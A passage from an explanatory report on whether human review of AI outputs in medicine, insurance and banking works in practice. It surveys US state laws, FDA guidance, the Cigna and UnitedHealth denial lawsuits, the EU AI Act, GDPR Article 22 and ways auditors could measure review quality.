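The third row is a weak point because the officer approves the scribe partly on the expectation that doctors will check its drafts, but the doctors may check less carefully because the practice has approved it. The officer can only guess at the remaining risk unless someone measures how many omissions the doctors catch.

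A national study covered 211 of England's 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (which plan local services). It found that 70.1% of digital deployments had no documented assurance against the two clinical safety standards, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*. Organisations averaged 1.1 full-time-equivalent clinical safety officers. The figures cover all kinds of digital technology, not only AI, and a missing document doesn't prove that nobody considered the risks. The researchers nevertheless concluded that NHS organisations are "systematically failing to comply", according to BMJ Group (2026), and want central assessment of products combined with local risk management. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed in September 2026.

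### Texas requires review, California rewards it

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment only if they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also stay within the scope of their licence, use AI only where no other law forbids that use, and tell patients about the AI. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and regulators can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations.

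Legislators softened the review duty as the bill progressed. The version first introduced in the Texas Legislature covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to check that the information was accurate before it entered the record. A later text, Kolkhorst's *S.B. No. 1188*, covered only diagnostic purposes but still required a review for accuracy. A House amendment then replaced the accuracy requirement with the medical board's standards. A doctor who reads a draft carefully but misses an invented allergy might have breached the earlier versions, but probably complies with the law as enacted. However, if the board's standards call for a complete record, they could cover omissions, which the accuracy wording did not clearly do. Because of the narrower scope, the law may not apply to an AI scribe that only summarises the conversation, though it probably applies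 to one that suggests a diagnosis.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to tell patients when AI generated a message, unless a licensed provider has reviewed it. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. California does not license medical assistants, so a draft that only a medical assistant has checked still needs the disclaimer. Messages about appointments and bills never need it.

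In April 2024, the bill still required a disclaimer on reviewed messages, along with a statement that a human had reviewed them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024). The committee reasoned that disclosure would let patients apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism". By August, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) listed the exemption for reviewed messages among recent amendments. *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare* (Metnick, Spinelli and Watson, 2024) explains that several state medical associations supported the exemption because they were concerned that the law would otherwise discourage providers from using AI to save time. After the amendments, the state's hospital and medical associations took a neutral position on the bill, as Farouk and Soares told the Senate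 in *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024).

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it helps to diagnose or treat disease, and many devices need the agency's clearance or approval before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

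- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a lab result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition depends on what the developer discloses and how urgent the decision is. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in studies, along with what is known and missing for the particular patient. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its output, and the FDA expects automation bias to increase under pressure. A tool that estimates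 a patient's future risk of a heart attack from blood pressure, smoking and lab results can therefore fall outside regulation, but not if it predicts a heart attack within 24 hours.

The FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Under the January 2026 revision, the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that recommends a single option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An example is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. The agency also accepts some risk scores. It made these changes without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual.

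Lawyers disagree about how much changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) stresses that more products can now reach the market without FDA review, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Both can be right, because the FDA largely kept the condition on independent review, but more products now depend on it since fewer fail the condition on recommendations. Independent review is also harder when the software recommends a single option, because a doctor shown one antibiotic only has to agree, rather than choose among three.

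### Review as a way out of other duties

Both California and the FDA's guidance drop another protection when a clinician reviews the AI's output. In California, a clinic need not tell a patient that AI wrote a message if a provider has read it. Under the FDA's guidance, developers need not go through the agency if their software lets a doctor examine its reasoning. British regulators have taken a similar approach to AI scribes. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* says that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Earlier, in June 2025, NHS England had wanted any scribe that summarises to be classed as a medical device, at least in the lowest class.

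There is a reasonable case for these exemptions. If California required the disclaimer on every AI-drafted message, a clinic would have less reason to pay a nurse or doctor to read the drafts, because it could send them unread with the same label. The exemption encourages review, which is more useful than a disclaimer. A doctor who has corrected and approved a message has also arguably made it their own, and patients never expected to be told that a typist or a template had produced the first version. The FDA's exemption gives developers a reason to explain their software, which helps doctors whether or not the agency ever looks at the product. It doesn't cover image-analysis software, which remains a device even though a radiologist reviews its findings.

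Neither rule requires evidence that the review works. The FDA's test is whether software is intended to let a clinician examine the basis of a recommendation, not whether clinicians do so. A developer can supply all the recommended information on a page that few doctors open, although the FDA says some developers may need usability tests. In California, a hurried provider who skims a message may still claim the exemption, so the patient gets no warning when it would be most useful. Metnick and colleagues note the worry that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advise providers to keep review from becoming a rubber stamp.

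When software is exempt from FDA review, patients lose an outside check, although a weaker one than they might assume. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission. The hospital's own committee may be the only body that tests exempt software before use.

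Several protections can all depend on a doctor spending a few seconds reading the AI's output. The developer avoids FDA review because a doctor can check the recommendation. The hospital's committee approves the tool for the same reason, and the clinic leaves out the disclaimer because the doctor did check the message. If the doctor misses an error, all of these safeguards fail together, much as Citibank's three checkers all failed because they shared one mistaken belief.

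The argument for disclosure is therefore stronger than the argument for FDA regulation of every decision-support tool. Device regulation is expensive, and applying it to every drug-interaction warning could delay useful tools. Telling the patient in one sentence that AI drafted a message and a named nurse reviewed it costs almost nothing. California's April draft would have required a similar disclosure, and Texas already requires both review and disclosure when practitioners use AI for diagnosis. The strongest objection to disclosure is that patients may distrust sound advice if they know software drafted it, and clinics may then give up a tool that gets patients faster answers.

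The FDA may soon take human review into account when it regulates generative AI as well. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, not yet policy, on devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering whether to base its expectations on a product's clinical significance and autonomy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A tool that drafts an X-ray report for a radiologist would presumably count as less autonomous than one that issues the report itself, and could face lighter requirements. How much lighter they should be depends on how many of the tool's errors radiologists catch.

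## Who approves AI-assisted coverage denials at health insurers?

Hospitals generally want a clinician to approve everything the software produces. At health insurers, software can usually approve a request for treatment by itself, but a denial on medical grounds generally needs a decision by a doctor or another qualified clinician. This is often a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review such cases.

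Many of these decisions are prior authorizations, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. In claims review, it decides after treatment. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey by state insurance regulators which found that 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning for a range of tasks, including prior authorization.

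### From a request to a refusal

Suppose a man has had back pain and a numb leg for three months, and his doctor asks the insurer to cover an MRI. The insurer's criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy first, which he has completed.

1. **Request.** The doctor's office sends the diagnosis, the procedure code and the clinical notes. The physiotherapist's letter is a scanned image.
2. **Automatic check.** Software compares the request with the criteria. Had it found the physiotherapy, it would have approved the MRI within seconds. It can't read the scan, so it sends the case for review with the remark "physiotherapy not documented".
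3. **Nurse.** A nurse can approve the request or ask for more information, but usually can't refuse it on medical grounds. This nurse passes it on.
4. **Medical director.** The doctor either opens the scanned letter and approves the MRI, or relies on the software's remark and refuses it.
5. **Letter.** If the answer is no, the insurer sends the reason and explains how to appeal.
6. **Appeal.** The patient can ask the insurer to reconsider, and can then usually take the case to an independent reviewer.

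The refusal letter would look the same whether the medical director had missed the physiotherapist's letter or never opened the file.

Requiring human sign-off only for refusals makes sense because a wrong refusal can deprive the patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. However, the requirement generally covers only refusals based on medical necessity. KFF points out that state laws on AI don't necessarily cover other refusals, such as when the insurer says the plan excludes a service.

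### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-known case involved software much simpler than today's AI. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from the insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, its doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, used a list of the tests and treatments that the insurer accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and medical directors denied them in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

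Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for one of the patients, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, even though the test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

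The records also suggest that the reviews were so short because longer ones would have cost too much. Former executives said that a conventional refusal, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Reading each file would probably have cost more than that, so the refusals would have saved money only if the doctors barely looked at the claims.

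Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so never stopped anyone from getting care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Patients had filed that lawsuit in July 2023, relying partly on Cigna's policies, which said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, because they used PxDx. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in March 2025 in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that Cigna's reading, which let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the policy's plain language. He also doubted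 that a doctor could oversee the algorithm at all in 1.2 seconds per claim.

This ruling is unusually direct about the value of a signature, but it came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The judge also dismissed some of the legal claims. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never processed their insurance claims.

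By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action in late October. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and nursing-home care

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over the tool's use in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that insurers run for people on Medicare. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment for care in skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealth says this is a "faulty premise" because the tool does not make coverage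 decisions. A spokesperson for its Optum division has said the same, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

As with Cigna, the case against UnitedHealth depends on what the insurer promised. Its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed.

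The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence they would need. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it, but it does not have to produce the source code. It must also hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the medical directors and care coordinators who make recommendations on this care. Those records could matter more than the technical ones, because staff had little freedom to disagree with the software's estimate if the company marked them down for departing from it.

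The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not show who made the decisions, since a company can also deny more claims by giving its doctors stricter criteria.

The plaintiffs argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that customers overpaid for their insurance because the price included human review that they did not receive. On this theory, even a member whose claims UnitedHealth always paid could have lost money.

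The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until the end of December 2026 to request class certification and says the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. Georgetown Law lists further scheduling orders from August and September, so those dates may have changed. No court has yet decided whether doctors at either insurer did the reviews the insurer had promised.

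### "Never used for a denial"

Insurers say they don't use AI to deny care. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer made a similar statement in July 2026, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical questions.

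Stacie Sutter's company handles billing for hospitals, so it has an interest in the dispute. She told TechTarget that the insurers' claim is technically true, but that software determines "which cases enter the denial risk pathway" and influences the state those cases are in when a clinician sees them.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Software approves 800 and sends 200 to clinicians, who refuse 50. The insurer then tightens the software so that it approves only 700. The other 100 requests now also go to clinicians, who refuse ten of them. Refusals have risen from 50 to 60, although a clinician signed every one and applied the same standards.

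Insurers can reasonably answer that if clinicians used to read all 1,000 requests, automatic approval spares most patients both the wait and the risk of a refusal. So whether the software leads to more refusals depends on what it replaced. Before Cigna added the nerve test to PxDx, it paid every claim for the test without review, so in that case the software created refusals. For most prior authorization systems, nobody outside the insurer can make this comparison. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, refusal and overturn rates separately for the requests that software sends to clinicians and those it doesn't.

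### What state laws require of the reviewer

States have responded mainly by requiring a person to make the decision, as many did before AI. California already allowed only a physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that rule. SB 1120, passed in 2024, added rules for software. According to the bill's official digest, as reproduced by CalMatters, an AI tool must base its output on specified information, and insurers must apply the tool fairly. The tool itself may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

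Arizona followed with a law in 2025. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four later laws, in Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington.

| Law | In force from | What must happen before a refusal on medical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A competent licensed professional considers the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances |
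| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | A licensed professional evaluates the clinical issues by reviewing the same three things |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | The insurer's medical director reviews the case individually and uses independent medical judgment |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the decision, and AI may not be its sole basis |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 2027 | A clinical peer participates in the review, and AI may not supersede the peer's judgment |
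| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | The person refusing uses independent medical judgment and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

A clinical peer is a clinician qualified in the relevant field. Georgia's law uses the word "participates", which could mean less than "decides", but RISE's *AI health insurance laws* describes the law as requiring a licensed provider to review and approve each denial.

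The differences between state laws matter most when a doctor approves refusals in batches. An insurer in Iowa could argue that AI was not the sole basis for a refusal because a doctor had agreed with it. Arizona and Utah require independent judgment, which is hard for an outsider to disprove. The wording of the California and Washington laws is easier to enforce because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. If the computer log shows that nobody opened the patient's history, the insurer will struggle to prove that anyone considered it.

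None of the six laws appears to set a minimum time per case or limit how many cases a reviewer may decide in a day. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he has seen requires human sign-off without specifying what that means. He also expects automation bias to develop over time. A minimum time per case would not ensure meaningful review, but it would have ruled out reviews of 1.2 seconds.

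The laws in Iowa, Utah and Washington also cover only prior authorization, as National Law Review describes them, whereas PxDx was used to refuse claims after treatment.

Washington's law requires more disclosure than most. An insurer must tell the patient the credentials and specialties of the clinician who oversaw a denial, and must report each year what percentage of its prior authorization denials were made with AI assistance. That percentage will depend on what insurers count as AI. Cigna, for example, says its claims process "is not powered by AI".

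### Why state laws miss many workers

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law, overrides state laws that "relate to" private employers' health plans, except those that regulate insurance. In the Cigna case, the judge held that California's physician-review rule falls within this exception. The rule is aimed at insurers and prevents them from selling a cheaper policy that lets software make the medical decisions.

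The exception doesn't help people whose employer is self-insured, meaning it pays claims from its own money and hires an insurer only to administer the plan. States generally can't apply their insurance laws to these plans. Two neighbours in Seattle might both need the same scan. One works for a bakery that buys a policy from an insurer, and the other for a supermarket chain that insures itself and pays the same insurer to process requests. The same software and medical director may handle both requests, but Washington's new law protects only the bakery worker. KFF says most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans.

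Those workers still have federal rights. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor hasn't explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. The department sued a large plan administrator for allegedly refusing claims in bulk without assessing each one. The settlement set up a fund for the affected patients, but there was no court ruling for others to rely on.

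In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to curb state AI laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that executive orders cannot override state laws, although the threat of federal lawsuits still pressures states.

### Medicare's AI pilot

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage prohibit insurers from basing a decision about medical necessity on an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. They also require a health professional to review any denial for lack of medical necessity.

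Traditional Medicare, which is government-run, has historically required little prior authorization. Since January 2026 the government has been testing wider use of it in six states through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Under the pilot, the government hires technology companies to screen requests for certain services with AI. Licensed clinicians must make the final decision on any denial, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Banks try to avoid this kind of conflict of interest when they decide whether to file a suspicious activity report.

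TechTarget reports that critics object to this incentive and to the pilot's low approval rates. The government chose services it considers prone to waste, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the refusals are wrong. Judging the refusals would require more information about the tools, and KFF says attempts to get it have already led to litigation.

### Checking the software as well

*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes the law professor Jennifer Oliva's proposal to regulate the software directly. States would test coverage algorithms before insurers could use them and monitor them afterwards. The law would place its duties on the software's vendors. Oliva argues that ERISA might then not block it, even for self-insured plans, because states would be regulating a product and not a health plan. She accepts that courts could disagree.

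The American Medical Association's 2026 policy on regular audits of AI review tools takes a similar approach, though insurers don't have to follow it. An auditor could sample the requests that software sent for review and check how many already met the insurer's criteria. In the MRI example, this would show that the software had failed to read scanned letters, even if the medical director had caught the mistake and approved the MRI.

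## What must a reviewer have for approval to be more than a formality?

Many rules require a person to review an AI output without specifying what that person needs to do it well. In a 2026 commentary on medical AI in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued for four conditions but did not test them. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. These conditions apply just as well to reviewers at a bank.

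### How each condition fails

Reviewers need to know how the system tends to go wrong. Suppose a bank's credit model gives low scores to people with short credit histories. An underwriter who doesn't know this sees a low score for a nurse who moved to the country last year, assumes she has missed payments, and refuses the loan. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, imagines a similar problem in a hospital. Software classifies the cells in a bone marrow sample, and the share of plasma cells helps determine whether the patient has multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The model gives one cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a different type. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", the pathologist can't tell which labels were close calls and deserve a second look.

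Even an expert reviewer needs enough time to check each output. A bank analyst with 90 alerts to clear in a day has about five minutes for each. That is enough to check a salary that arrived twice, but not to trace money through four accounts, so the analyst accepts the software's summary. Hospitals can lose review time by booking more patients before they know how much time the AI saves. For example, a clinic may buy an ambient scribe and add two patients to each session because the doctors no longer type their notes. The doctors then have more drafts to check and less time for each. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this pattern in a sample of 64 Reddit threads, mostly from nursing forums. The evidence is thin, since the main findings on AI documentation came from four threads, and in only two did people predict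 that AI would raise their workload.

Authority to overrule an AI output is of little use if using it brings the reviewer too much risk or extra work. If a lender lets loan officers overrule the credit score but takes away part of their bonus when that borrower later defaults, they will rarely overrule a refusal, because they lose nothing by refusing a good customer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), which argues that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. Agreeing with the tool could lead to needless treatment. Overriding it means documenting the decision, justifying the lack of a biopsy and reassuring the patient, who will come to harm if the tool was right.

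A reviewer may also have the right to object but no power to change what happens. A payments officer might notice at 7 p.m. that an AI agent is sending suppliers' money to the wrong account, when only the vendor can pause the agent and its help desk is closed until nine the next morning. A doctor performing a colonoscopy can ignore the software's marks on the screen. But *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that the doctor can't inspect the training data, modify an update or independently detect that the tool's performance has drifted. If an update makes the software worse at spotting flat polyps, each doctor can correct only the misses they happen to notice. The paper adds that clinicians must be able to work safely when the system is unavailable. A hospital that can't run its clinics without the software will be reluctant to switch it off.

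A reviewer also needs to know the case, as well as the system. The compliance officer who approved the home-care agency's suspicious activity report could have met all four conditions and still missed the sentence the software invented about the customer, which could be found only by checking the case file. Atiku and colleagues therefore include access to records and context when they compare what a particular reviewer must check with what they can check. A doctor may have what they need to approve a message about a repeat prescription, but not a discharge summary that depends on what the night nurse saw.

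### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns most of these conditions into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers the provider, which develops the system, and Article 26 covers the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, which uses it.

| Condition | What the provider's design must let the reviewer do (Article 14) | What the deployer must ensure the reviewer has (Article 26) |
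|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and interpret its output correctly | Competence and training |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it |
| Authority | Disregard, override or reverse an output | Authority |
| Ability to intervene | Stop the system safely | Support |

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, also requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, because a tired analyst can know about automation bias and still accept a summary without checking it. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system in use and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

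The missing row, review time, matters most in practice. A bank could train its reviewers, let them overrule the software, give them a stop button and then allow them only 20 seconds per case. Whether that breaks the law depends on how regulators interpret "support". Legislators wrote a stricter check for software that identifies people remotely from their face or another biometric feature, but not for software used in credit or medicine. At least two competent people must separately verify a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

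The list of high-risk systems also leaves gaps. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, sets prices or assesses risk in life and health insurance, or forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The insurance category does not obviously cover a tool that recommends refusing to pay for treatment. The creditworthiness category excludes fraud detection, and a program that drafts a bank's suspicious activity reports is probably not on the list either. Atiku and colleagues explain that software is not high-risk merely because it writes clinical text. An ambient scribe is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess.

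These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

- Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and insurance pricing.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, which include medical devices.
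- Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption for older systems is broad. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a credit model in November 2027, the recitals (the law's explanatory introduction) allow it to keep selling the model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption also covers lenders who buy the model later. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including some that might make the model easier to oversee.

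The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

The European Commission may limit Article 14, the AI Act's human oversight requirement, for medical devices where other EU product law gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where. Such a limit would be hard to justify, because *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* finds that the EU's medical device regulation contains no specific oversight requirement.

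### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires the automated decision or the person explicitly consents to it. In these two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

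Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations an incentive to add a person's signature. European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole in their guidance, under which a token gesture does not count and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

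The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

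This reasoning makes a signature a much weaker defence. Suppose a lender's staff sign every refusal, but last year they approved only three of the 2,000 applicants with scores below the cut-off. The refused applicants could argue that the score decided their cases. But the court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. The case also involved an outside agency, so a lender that calculates its own scores could argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

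Patients are in a weaker position. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* explains that the right to human intervention probably applies at the last stage of an automated decision, because involving a person earlier would take the decision outside Article 22. Most medical AI advises a clinician, who formally decides. A patient whose doctor approves the software's recommendation without reading it may therefore lose the right to human intervention. To regain it, the patient would have to show that the approval was a token gesture, or persuade a court to extend the SCHUFA reasoning to medicine.

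### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can themselves do harm. He compared what 41 such policies expected of people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice and often override good advice for poor reasons.

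Green argues that the rules then give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a system it would struggle to defend on its merits, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When the person doesn't, the blame falls on a front-line employee instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. Green also wants the public to be able to examine and reject that case.

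In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) argues that human review of health AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. The FCA has given a similar warning about box-ticking in finance.

The best reply to Green is that oversight often fails because organisations set it up badly, which they can fix. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the work into layers, so no one person has to catch everything. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across patients, and a governance committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients. When Gaube and colleagues applied their planning template to a hiring system, they noticed that two people shared oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Reviewers can also have information the software lacks, such as what a customer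 told the branch. Removing them would leave the flawed system in place with one fewer check.

This is a good argument for keeping reviewers, but it does not answer Green's main objection. Gaube and colleagues showed that their template helps people think through an arrangement, but not that the arrangement then prevents harm. They also accept that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. The evidence Green demands is therefore still needed, especially where the law drops another protection because a person reviews the output, as California does when it waives its disclaimer for patient messages. His remedy is harder to apply here because he wrote about governments, which answer to voters, whereas a private bank or hospital would have to make its case to a regulator or an internal committee.

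### What an auditor could inspect

An auditor can't observe whether a reviewer was thinking, but can find useful traces in the software's logs and the organisation's records. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists several such traces for hospitals, including edits, overrides, acceptances and the actions that followed.

**Time per item** is the easiest to check. Reading a 600-word narrative takes at least two minutes, before the reviewer opens any of the underlying records. If half of all approvals took less than 30 seconds, most of those narratives went unread. The auditor should look at the full range of times, because an average of three minutes can hide hundreds of five-second approvals among a few long ones. Knowing whether the reviewer opened the source documents also helps. Short times are strong evidence that no review took place, as they were for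 Cigna's doctors. Long times are only weak evidence of a review, because the reviewer may have left the screen open while away.

**Rates of change and rejection** are harder to interpret. In this invented example, three banks each review 1,000 drafts and reject 2% of them:

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Faulty drafts rejected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 0 | 0 | 20 |
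| Faulty drafts approved | 0 | 180 | 20 |

Suppose Bank A's reviewers catch every fault and reject nothing else, Bank B's miss nine faults in ten, and Bank C's reject only good drafts. An auditor can't tell which bank is which from rejection rates alone. A low rate could come from good software or careless reviewers, and a high rate could come from reviewers rejecting the wrong drafts. The auditor needs an expert to recheck a random sample of drafts, including approved ones.

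Comparing rejection rates reveals more than looking at a single rate. If the bank assigns cases at random and one reviewer rejects 8% while a colleague rejects 0.1%, at least one of them is applying the wrong standard. If a vendor's update doubles the number of faulty drafts and the rejection rate stays the same, the reviewers probably aren't reading closely. The content of reviewers' edits also matters, because a reviewer who fixes commas in every draft has a high edit rate but may never have checked a fact.

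**What happened after an objection** takes more work to establish. The auditor could pick 20 cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the software and check whether the output changed before it took effect or a manager restored the original, whether anyone told the people who could fix the tool, and whether the same fault returned. An investigator who keeps deleting the same invented sentence looks diligent when judged by time spent and corrections made, so only this check would reveal that nobody had fixed the tool. Personnel records, like those UnitedHealth must hand over, can show whether objecting hurt the reviewer's pay or rating. Research offers little guidance here. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, found no studies that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

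## Do clinicians catch the errors they are asked to catch?

Experiments with planted errors suggest that clinicians miss many of them. In one experiment on messages to patients, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

### Faulty replies to patients

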